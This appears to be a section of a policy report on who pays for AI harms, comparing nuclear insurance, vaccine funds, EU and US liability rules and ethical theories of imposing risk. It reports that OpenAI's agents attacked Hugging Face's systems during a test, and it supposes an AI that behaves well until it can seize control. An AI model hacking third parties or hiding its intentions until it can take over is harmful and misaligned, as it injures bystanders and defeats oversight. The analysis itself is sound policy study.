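An entry can also benefit one group and endanger another. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the nine months to September. Dina also cites a Financial Times report of $16.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter. If that is right, Anthropic received about $33 billion over the nine months, including roughly $1.7 to $2.3 billion from customers who broke the rules. Some of those customers may have done nothing dangerous, but anyone they harmed belongs in a different row from the shareholders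 who gained.

### The data centre votes

Of the exposed groups in the table, only residents near data centres have voted directly on whether to accept the exposure. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures and favoured limiting data centres in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

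The votes are impressive, but they don't measure national opinion. Ohio held 21 of the 41, nine were only advisory, and people are more likely to force a vote where opposition is already strong. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers have fought for years.

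These objections concern the building and its effects on the neighbourhood. Residents did not vote on whether anyone should train a dangerous model there, and a town that bans a data centre is just as exposed to a model trained in the next county.

Still, some of the measures are useful examples of giving exposed people more control. In Grove City, Ohio, large developments now need voters' approval. In Perry, Ohio, developers of the largest data centres must give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax breaks. A guarantee protects residents better than a right to sue, because the developer has to arrange the money before anything goes wrong.

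### Why companies underprice large risks

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the owners can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $100 million. The other $900 million is external risk, even if the law makes the company liable for all of the harm.

A court can order a company to pay $100 billion, but a company with only $10 billion can't pay the rest. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 paper and pointed out that such a company will also take too little care to prevent harm.

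Suppose a safety measure costs $200 million and would halve the chance of the accident. It would reduce the expected harm by $500 million, so it is well worth the price. But it would reduce the owners' expected loss by only $50 million, so owners who care only about money would refuse to buy it.

Frontier companies are now worth far more than $10 billion, which moves the problem to larger disasters.

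| Company's worth | Harm, with a 1% chance | Owners' expected loss | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| $965 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $965 billion | $10 trillion | $9.65 billion | $100 billion |

In principle, the owners in the middle row bear the whole risk. But a company's valuation could collapse after it caused a disaster, and victims might then be able to collect only from its cash and equipment. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that a single equipment lease commits it to about $125 billion in rent over five years. Victims would have to compete with the company's other creditors.

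Companies may also underestimate the chance of an accident. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risk, since they invest where more cautious competitors hold back. Economists call this the winner's curse. If a company believes the chance of an accident is 0.1 per cent when it is really 1 per cent, the prospect of paying for all the harm won't make it careful enough.

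### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

The American nuclear industry had to settle who would pay for a disaster before it could grow. Utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a Brookhaven National Laboratory study, which estimated that the worst accident could cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The scientists thought such an accident extremely unlikely but could only guess at the odds.

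Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Plant owners had to buy the $60 million of private insurance available, and the government would pay up to $500 million more. The law capped total liability at $560 million. That was 8 per cent of the property damage in the worst case, and it also had to cover deaths and injuries.

The industry now provides most of the money. Each plant's owner buys $500 million of private insurance, and if that runs out after an accident, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute. This brings the total to more than $16 billion, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The worst case estimated in 1957 would cost about $80 billion in today's money, so the total now covers about a fifth of it.

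Victims might have to wait for much of that sum. Each reactor's owner can be required to contribute at most $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion for all 95 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. Congress would have to approve any payment above the limit, and the law does not specify where the money would come from.

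In return for the cap, owners accept all liability for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Victims then don't have to prove that anyone was careless or work out which supplier made the faulty part.

People living near planned plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap, and a federal judge ruled it unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978 in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. It held that the cap was a reasonable way to encourage nuclear power, and that victims got a fair substitute for ordinary lawsuits, partly because Congress had promised to act if damages exceeded the cap. The residents had been able to sue because the courts accepted that the plants would probably not exist without the cap, which meant that the law arranging their compensation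 also helped create the danger.

The American Nuclear Society's *The Price-Anderson Act* defends the system because it makes a large pool of money available for prompt payment. Trout adds that nuclear insurers employ specialist engineers to inspect plants. The industry also has its own safety institute, whose warnings to one utility's board led to the chief executive's dismissal. These are advantages over having only a right to sue.

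The main argument against the cap is that it is a subsidy. A plant owner doesn't have to insure against the worst accidents, so nuclear power looks cheaper than it is and the people nearby carry the rest of the risk. Making only the owner liable also gives suppliers less reason to be careful.

But removing the cap wouldn't by itself ensure that victims are paid. Japan had no cap when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011. The plant's owner couldn't pay, so the government took control of the company and lent it money. By 2016 the government estimated the total cost of the disaster at about $190 billion, more than ten times the American limit.

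No American nuclear accident has yet caused damage to the public that exceeded the first layer of insurance. Payments after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came to about $71 million. The system has therefore handled small claims, but the part intended for a catastrophe has never been used.

### The vaccine injury fund

Congress used a different method for vaccines in 1986. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market, and officials feared shortages. The new law sent most claims to a federal fund, which began operating in 1988. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, pays for the fund.

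A family doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. Officials keep a table of known injuries and the period after vaccination in which each usually appears. If an injury matches the table, the fund normally presumes that the vaccine caused it. The fund has paid out more than $5 billion.

Congress set the fund's maximum payment for a death at $250,000 and has never raised it, so inflation has removed about two-thirds of its value. The fund also does not cover Covid-19 vaccines. Those claims go to a separate emergency programme, which had paid only a few dozen of about 14,000 by 2025.

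A similar fund could cover some AI harms, such as the cost of restoring a hospital's computers after an attack. It would be especially useful when victims can't identify whose model caused the damage. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that suing companies doesn't help when an AI agent has no owner. A fund financed by a tax on all developers could still pay the victims.

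But a flat tax doesn't reward a careful company or punish a reckless one. This matters less for the vaccine fund because regulators test vaccines before anyone sells them. Vaccines also cause injuries one at a time, and most people who face the risk get protection from a disease in return. An AI fund would need similar safety rules, and a single accident that harmed many people could bankrupt it.

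### What Europe's rules cover

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The AI Act mostly lets regulators fine companies, which doesn't compensate the people harmed.

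The EU's revised product liability rules apply from 9 December 2026. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains, people harmed by an AI agent will be able to claim compensation from the company that sells it under its own brand, without proving fault. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm, though courts can presume this in some cases where the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

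Under the rules, only individuals can claim, and only for products that a company has put on the market. The rules exclude purely financial losses, which matters for agents that handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent.

Hugging Face is a company, and OpenAI's agents attacked it during an internal test, so it would have had no claim under the new rules if they had applied in July. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists harm during testing among the issues that have revived the debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well as products.

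### The American dispute over who should pay

Americans harmed by AI mostly have to rely on ordinary state law. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Another suit concerns attacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Kovacs' *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

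Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that he asked for $100 million in computing power and full records of what the agents did. A well-known technology company may get something by asking publicly, but a small business would have much less leverage if an agent stole its customer records.

In most cases, victims must prove that the company was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care. Under the alternative, strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that frontier AI is dangerous enough to be treated the same way.

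Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks courts are unlikely to agree if they regard AI as socially useful. Porcaro favours strict liability but admits that courts have traditionally applied it to physical harm, which would exclude most data theft. A legislature could change that, and the Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a law for catastrophic harm. It argues that victims can't prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence. That is sometimes too pessimistic, since a court can infer that something was wrong when a driverless car runs a red light. But it would be much harder to infer why one of a thousand agents attacked a server.

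Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, lists several objections to strict liability. It might not work, and it could discourage developers from publishing models that anyone can copy. That could be a benefit if the model is dangerous, but it would also harm small companies that rely on free models. Strict liability might also lead AI companies to compete with their customers, presumably because a developer that must pay for an agent's mistakes would prefer to run the whole service itself.

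States have done little so far to compensate victims. California's SB 53 lets the state seek up to $1 million for each violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's valuation in May, and the money doesn't go to people the model has hurt. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois on who is responsible for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI supported a bill limiting developers' liability (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*).

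OpenAI's position seems to have shifted after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). Stanciuc reports that Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves.

Congress might override the states before they go much further. A House draft from June 2026 would block some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. Separately, President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

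Supporters of a single federal rule say that fifty different state rules would stifle innovation and burden small developers most. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies that blocking state rules could leave nothing in their place. Compensation for injuries comes mainly from state law. If Congress overrides that law and lets only federal officials enforce the federal rule that replaces it, victims could have less recourse than they do now.

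Other members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* covers a House Democrat's draft that would help injured people sue developers.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could solve much of the judgment-proof problem. If the $10 billion company had to insure against the full $100 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $1 billion a year. The $200 million safety measure would then cut the premium by $500 million, so the company would buy it. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the measure reduces the risk.

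Insurers are moving away from covering AI liabilities. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude these liabilities from some business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Under these exclusions, the business that used the AI has to pay for the harm itself, and if it can't, the victim bears the loss.

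The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 per cent of a $100 billion loss. Anthropic warned potential investors that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. According to Franzen, Anthropic also said that losses from a severe enough incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can pay, and that its contractual limits on liability might not hold up.

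Trout proposes a version of the nuclear system for AI developers, who would have to buy insurance and would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The law would cap their liability well above what they could pay themselves, and nobody else would be liable. Trout expects insurers to form a single pool, study how accidents might happen, and press for stricter rules.

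*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI. But a nuclear accident has a known location and leaves radiation that inspectors can measure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind should have. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that policy limits protect nuclear insurers from the largest losses, so even they have less reason to worry about the worst accidents.

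### Making companies pay for near misses

A court can't collect damages after a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would let courts add punitive damages when the same danger causes a smaller accident, to reflect the larger risk the company took. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) describes these smaller accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

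Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the second risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. The company will face a court over the smaller accident only one time in ten, so the court should add $10 billion to the $50 million. The company would then pay an average of $1 billion for the larger risk, which gives it a reason to reduce that risk.

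To calculate the award, a judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of mass death, and experts could disagree about whether it was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The award would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $10 million under the second. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the ordinary damages, and the $10 billion award would be 200 times. Weil accepts that the law would have to change, and would also require companies to carry insurance so that they could pay.

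The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. If an AI behaves well until it can take control, there may be no earlier accident to bring to court. The proposal would work better for dangers such as cyberattacks, where early failures tend to resemble later ones.

### Sharing the profits

Some proposals would share the gains from AI instead of paying for particular injuries. Under a windfall clause, which researchers at Oxford proposed in 2020, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's operating profit in its first profitable quarter was $974 million, and profits at that rate would have to grow about 300-fold before the company owed anything.

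In 2025 Amodei suggested a tax of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue. Such a tax would have raised about $490 million from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, which is about $1.40 per American or 6 cents per person worldwide. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing, since the company made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months.

OpenAI already has a form of profit-sharing, because the nonprofit that controls it held about 26 per cent of the company after its 2025 restructuring. The nonprofit can spend money from this stake on public benefits, but it has no duty to pay anyone harmed by OpenAI's models.

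Profit-sharing could help workers who lose income because of AI, since they usually have nobody to sue. It could also reach people in poorer countries, if the company or government in charge chose to include them. But it pays out only when AI makes a profit, and a company that has just caused a disaster may have none to share.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Anthropic warned of "catastrophic existential risks to humanity" in its filing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*. A company that promised to pay for human extinction would never have to do so, because nobody would be left to claim. People who would have been born later would also lose everything, and no court could hear their case.

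If an AI or a dictator took lasting control, people would survive, but the courts and governments that enforce compensation might not. Even in ordinary conditions, money can help with the consequences of a harm but doesn't restore what the person lost. Compensation for a death goes to relatives, and compensating a blackmail victim doesn't make the thieves forget what they have read.

The victims of many smaller AI harms will be impossible to identify, like the people harmed when a drug is delayed, so nobody will compensate them. For example, AI-generated lies might change a close election, or bad advice might slightly raise the number of suicides. By contrast, Marshall Islanders exposed to nuclear tests knew who had set off the bomb.

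## Judging whether a net benefit permits imposing risk on others

Anyone who says fast deployment is justified even though some victims will not be compensated has to rely on premise 6, that those exposed may be made to bear the risk because the total benefits exceed the total harms. Economists and philosophers have argued over this premise for decades, mostly about factories, vaccines and nuclear power.

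### Three cases

Three invented cases help to compare their answers.

1. *A medical model with rare errors.* Doctors use it on a million patients a year. It saves 1,000 who would otherwise have died, and its mistakes kill 50 who would otherwise have lived. Patients know this and can refuse.
2. *A coding model that helps attackers.* A million customers gain $10,000 each. Criminals use it too, and 10,000 of the 100 million people who don't use it lose $200,000 each.
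3. *A small chance of killing everyone.* A very powerful model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing human extinction. Otherwise it leads to treatments that raise average remaining life from 40 years to 45.

All three models have a net benefit. The medical model saves 950 more people than it kills, and the coding model brings $10 billion in gains and $2 billion in losses. The third model raises average life expectancy by almost five years, to about 44.96 years (0.999 × 45).

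### The compensation test

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed the compensation test in 1939. Kaldor used the example of Britain's Corn Laws, whose repeal made bread cheaper and landlords poorer. Repeal passed the test if everyone else gained enough to pay the landlords for their losses and still be better off. Kaldor thought that whether anyone should actually pay the landlords was a political question that economists couldn't answer.

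The coding model passes the test because its winners could pay the victims $2 billion and keep $8 billion, and it passes by the same margin if they pay nothing. Passing therefore shows that the victims could be paid, but anyone claiming that they are no worse off needs separate evidence that they were paid.

Governments often use similar reasoning. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025) describes weighing risks, costs and benefits as probably the most used economic method for judging technological projects in the United States, and notes that nearly all the country's regulatory agencies use it routinely.

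One defence of imposing risk for a net benefit is that people who lose from one decision will gain from another. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a region that expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many separate accidents, choosing the lower expected number will almost certainly save lives. But Hansson points out that this argument fails for rare or unique events, and that no number of other decisions could make up for a nuclear war. The defence also fails if the same people lose every time.

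Even when the totals are reliable, Hansson doesn't think comparing them is enough to decide what to do. He imagines a gas leak at a factory. A repairman could fix it but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

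The test's result also depends on people's income. Someone with a tenth of an American's income will usually accept much less money for the same danger, so a company can pass the test more easily by exposing poorer people to the risk.

When a risk could kill, the result depends on whether we apply the test before or after the risk is taken. At the American figure of $10 million per life, the compensation for a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is $10,000. Paying that to all 8.2 billion people would cost $82 trillion, which is less than the world produces in a year, so the third model might pass the test if we apply it beforehand. Compensation would be impossible after an extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it.

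### What risks people accept

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics and economic data to estimate how much risk the public accepts. His paper, *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that society had already found acceptable balances between benefit and danger "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". His best-known finding was that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when the risks are voluntary, as in skiing, than when they are involuntary. He also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable.

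Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got very different results. Acceptable voluntary risk rose with the benefit to the power 1.8, and acceptable involuntary risk with about the sixth power. On those curves, doubling the benefit multiplies acceptable voluntary risk by about 3.5 and acceptable involuntary risk by about 64, so the ratio between them changes with the benefit. The involuntary curve was also fitted to only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen agreed that choice and personal control matter, but called any specific ratio speculative.

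A deeper problem with Starr's method is that people may put up with a risk because they can't avoid it. In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people directly, having 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their husbands rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants said they would accept higher risks for greater benefits, but they thought most current risks were too high, and the existing risks bore little relation to the benefits.

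Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with a more varied group of Americans. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order as participants had almost 40 years earlier. Dread, which includes fear of catastrophic and fatal consequences, had more influence than before, and it now depended more on whether people chose the risk and could control it.

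The averages can hide disagreement. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average they wanted almost no change in the risk. If half the group wanted guns to be ten times safer and the other half would accept ten times the danger, the average would look the same.

By these findings, the medical model is easiest to accept because patients choose it. People exposed to attackers who use the coding model have no such choice, so they would tolerate much less risk. The third model's risk is involuntary, uncontrollable and catastrophic, so people would probably tolerate it least. Starr's trial and error can't set a limit for that risk, since nobody could correct the first error. But these studies measure what people accept, and a majority might accept something that is unfair to everyone else.

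### Nozick on prohibition and compensation

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people have rights that nobody may violate for the sake of a greater total benefit. He then asked why we shouldn't let people violate rights as long as they pay full compensation. One of his answers is that this would make people afraid. If anyone could break your arm as long as they paid you for the injury, you would worry about it even if nobody ever did it, and nobody would compensate you for the worry.

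Another answer is that full compensation only returns victims to where they started, without giving them any of the gains. If the coding model's developer and customers paid $2 billion in compensation, they would keep the whole $8 billion surplus. The people exposed could have bargained for a share of that surplus if their permission had been required first.

Risk is difficult for this theory because if every small chance of harming someone violates their rights, nobody may drive. Ignoring risks below some threshold would solve this, but Nozick saw no principled way for a believer in rights to set one. In a passage that Hansson quotes, Nozick notes that on the traditional view "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". If no theft is too small to count, it is hard to see why some chances of death would be too small. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complains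 that philosophers trying to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have produced little more than sketches.

Nozick proposed that society may prohibit an activity that is too dangerous, but must compensate people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If society stops someone with epilepsy from driving, it should help them get around another way, but it owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on a stranger.

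On this view the medical model is acceptable because patients agree to use it. The coding model's developer would at least have to compensate victims of the attacks, although Nozick might first blame the criminals who carry them out. The third model looks closest to Russian roulette, because the dead can't receive compensation. A defender could answer that a one-in-a-thousand risk is low enough to ignore, but would then have to set a threshold and justify it.

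### Prospects beforehand and victims afterwards

Contractualism is the view that an action is right if it can be justified to each person it affects. T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists compare the strongest objection any one person has to each option, and they don't add up smaller objections from different people. So they would save one person's life rather than spare any number of people a headache.

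Whether a net benefit permits imposing a risk is clear when everyone knows who will suffer, but less so when nobody does. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, proposes judging a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains Frick's argument with the example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines.

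- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 is certain to keep 999,000 children healthy, but will fail for 1,000 children whose names we know.

If we judge by who ends up harmed, we must choose Vaccine 1. About 1,000 children will die with Vaccine 2, and each of them has a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg. But suppose we care only about Ann, one of the million children. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell each of them that Vaccine 2 was in their interest, though we can't say that to the 1,000 named children about Vaccine 3.

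Rüger finds this argument seductive but objects that it makes too much depend on what we happen to know. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one weak box, killing Zeta, or shoot at the 25 strong ones, disfiguring their occupants and lowering the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. A contractualist should save Zeta. But suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's life then has an expected value of 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on Frick's view we should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why the boxes being opaque should make that right.

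This objection matters for AI because a developer can choose what to find out. Suppose most of the 50 people the medical model kills have the same rare disease. Testing for this would identify people who would be better off without the model, but without the test, every patient's prospects still look good. Frick has a partial answer. He allows us to act in ignorance only when finding out would take more than we can reasonably be expected to spend, so a developer who skips a cheap test has no excuse.

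The two methods give the most different answers for the coding model. Before the release, each non-user has a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $200,000, an expected loss of $20. A customer would lose $10,000 if nobody released the model, so the customer has the stronger objection and the developer may release it. If we compare objections after the harm has happened, a victim who has lost $200,000 has a much stronger objection than the customer, so the developer should not have released it.

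Compensation would solve most of this. Charging each customer $2,000 would raise the full $2 billion, leaving each customer $8,000 ahead and every victim repaid. But the charge is hard to require if we judge it by people's prospects beforehand, because it takes $2,000 from each customer to improve each non-user's prospects by $20. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* reaches the same conclusion more generally, arguing that a contractualist who looks only at prospects beforehand can't explain why victims of risky but useful activities should get reasonable compensation.

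Looking only at outcomes has the opposite fault. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that it makes the risks of most public policy difficult to justify, since almost any large programme will harm somebody badly. Deploying the medical model is probably still justifiable, because the 1,000 people it saves would have died without it, and their objections are as strong as those of the 50 it kills. Scanlon allows the number of people on each side to decide between equally strong objections.

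Neither method works well for the risk of extinction. Someone who would never receive the new treatments loses 0.1 per cent of 40 years, or about 15 days of life expectancy, if the model is launched, while someone who would receive them loses nearly five years if nobody builds it. If we judge by prospects, the second person has the stronger objection, so the launch may go ahead. Judging by outcomes gives no clear answer, because there is a 99.9 per cent chance that there will be no victims. Discounting the objection to dying by that probability takes us back to judging by prospects, but if we don't discount it, we would also have to ground every plane that might crash into a house.

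A one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies gives each person the same risk of death as a plan that is certain to kill one person in a thousand at random. The plan would kill 8.2 million people, but humanity would continue. Contractualists have trouble explaining why extinction is worse than the plan's outcome, because they don't add up deaths across people, and people who never come to exist can't object.

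### Hansson's fair system of risk

As he did in 2003, Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to danger by other people and asks when it can be overridden. He rejects the rule that a larger benefit to someone else justifies overriding it. But he also rejects the rule that each risk must benefit the person exposed to it, because that would forbid other people's driving, which endangers him and does him no good.

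His solution is to let people exchange risks. Other drivers may endanger him if he may endanger them in the same way and they all gain from having cars. The risks don't have to match. You might live near a factory whose products you never buy, while someone far away lives near the factory that makes the products you do buy. Both of you can gain from a system that allows both factories.

It isn't enough for everyone to benefit, because a society could put all its dangerous work on a lower class whose members end up only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson therefore adds that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". The developer then has to justify exposing a particular person, and can't just point out that the risk is small.

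The medical model could meet this condition if its benefits and errors fall on the same groups. The coding model doesn't meet it as described, but might if non-users received free security tools and prompt compensation. The third model would need a guarantee that people everywhere will get the treatments, and nobody has made one. Hansson doesn't say how equal a fair share has to be, so a developer and a Kenyan farmer could both accept his rule and still disagree about whether a particular offer meets it.

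### Where the answers agree and differ

| Approach | Medical model | Coding model | Chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation test | Allowed | Allowed, even if nobody pays | Allowed if the expected gain is large enough |
| Starr and Fischhoff | More acceptable because voluntary | Acceptable only at much lower risk | Least acceptable |
| Nozick | Allowed with consent | Compensation at least | Forbidden, unless the risk is low enough to ignore |
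| Frick: prospects beforehand | Allowed after reasonable testing | Allowed, perhaps without compensation | Allowed on these figures |
| Contractualism: who ends up harmed | Probably allowed | Forbidden without compensation | No clear answer |
| Hansson | Allowed if benefits and errors are fairly spread | Allowed only with protection and a fair share | Forbidden until everyone has a fair share |

The medical model is acceptable on every approach, provided patients know about the errors and the developer has looked for groups the model harms. Compensating the coding model's victims would resolve most of the disagreement about it. Compensation can't resolve the disagreement over extinction, because that disagreement depends on what counts as a justification to each person.

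### Would requiring consent forbid ordinary life?

If nobody may expose others to danger without their permission, any one person can stop everyone else from driving. Hansson adds that one person could veto a neighbour's coal fire because of its smoke, and the neighbour could veto that person's car. Such vetoes would create "a society of stalemates". Häggström, who wants consent before anyone builds superintelligence, accepts that asking every person would amount to a total ban.

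This defeats the demand for unanimous consent, but people's agreement may still matter. We tolerate other people's driving partly because we may drive too, and because drivers must pass tests, carry insurance and obey laws that we can vote to change. Very few people will ever train a frontier model, so AI development lacks the reciprocity that helps make driving fair.

Some philosophers appeal instead to hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to if they were well informed and didn't know their own place in society. Hansson objects that such people might still follow different rules. The philosopher John Rawls thought they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, in which case they would refuse a launch that might kill everyone. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose the best average outcome, so they might accept the launch. A developer who says that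 people would agree if they understood has to explain which rule those people would use.

### People who will die without new treatments

A patient with a year to live has a strong reason to want AI medicine soon. They may die if it comes later, while most other people would lose much less by waiting. Contractualists should give great weight to this patient's objection to delay, and critics of fast deployment often say too little about it.

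Suppose an experimental drug could cure a dying man but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of releasing a plague that kills his town. Many people think we have a stronger duty not to kill than to save, but that doesn't remove the man's claim to be saved. A better answer is that his claim is to treatment, which doesn't entitle him to decide for the town. He may accept any danger to himself, but the choice isn't his alone when the drug also endangers others, even though he will die if the town refuses.

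The town would still owe the patient a serious effort to find another cure. For AI, that could mean funding medical models that don't carry the larger risk, or speeding up clinical trials. Nozick's rule about compensating people for prohibitions also supports this, although he wrote it for people who lose an activity of their own. If no safer route exists, the patient's claim remains just as strong and supports a shorter delay, or at least requires those who want a longer one to explain how it would improve safety.

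### Everyone shares the risk and the benefit

In Bostrom's surgery comparison, everyone is the patient, so launching AI doesn't sacrifice one group for another, and objections about factories and their neighbours don't seem to apply. Frick's argument about Ann and the vaccine supports Bostrom here, because we can defend a choice to each person if it improves everyone's prospects.

But the launch has to improve everyone's prospects, and a good average doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the third model's risk is 10 per cent and its treatments add five years to every survivor's life.

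| Person | Years left without the launch | Expected years with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 40 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | Gains 6 months |
| 20-year-old | 60 | 0.9 × 65 = 58.5 | Loses 18 months |
| 80-year-old | 9 | 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 | Gains over 3½ years |
| Average person who can't get the treatments | 40 | 0.9 × 40 = 36 | Loses 4 years |

The average improves even though the young and the excluded lose. But with Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, even the 20-year-old gains enormously, so his best reply is that a large enough benefit makes these differences unimportant. That reply is strong for people who will receive the treatments and want to live that long, but it doesn't apply to anyone else.

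A surgeon can also tell a patient how many people have died in earlier operations. There is no such record for superintelligence. Hansson points out that for people outside a field, most of the risk may come from the chance that the experts are wrong. Suppose experts put the danger at 0.1 per cent, but there is a 5 per cent chance that their analysis is flawed and the danger is 10 per cent. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 10, or about 0.6 per cent, six times the experts' estimate.

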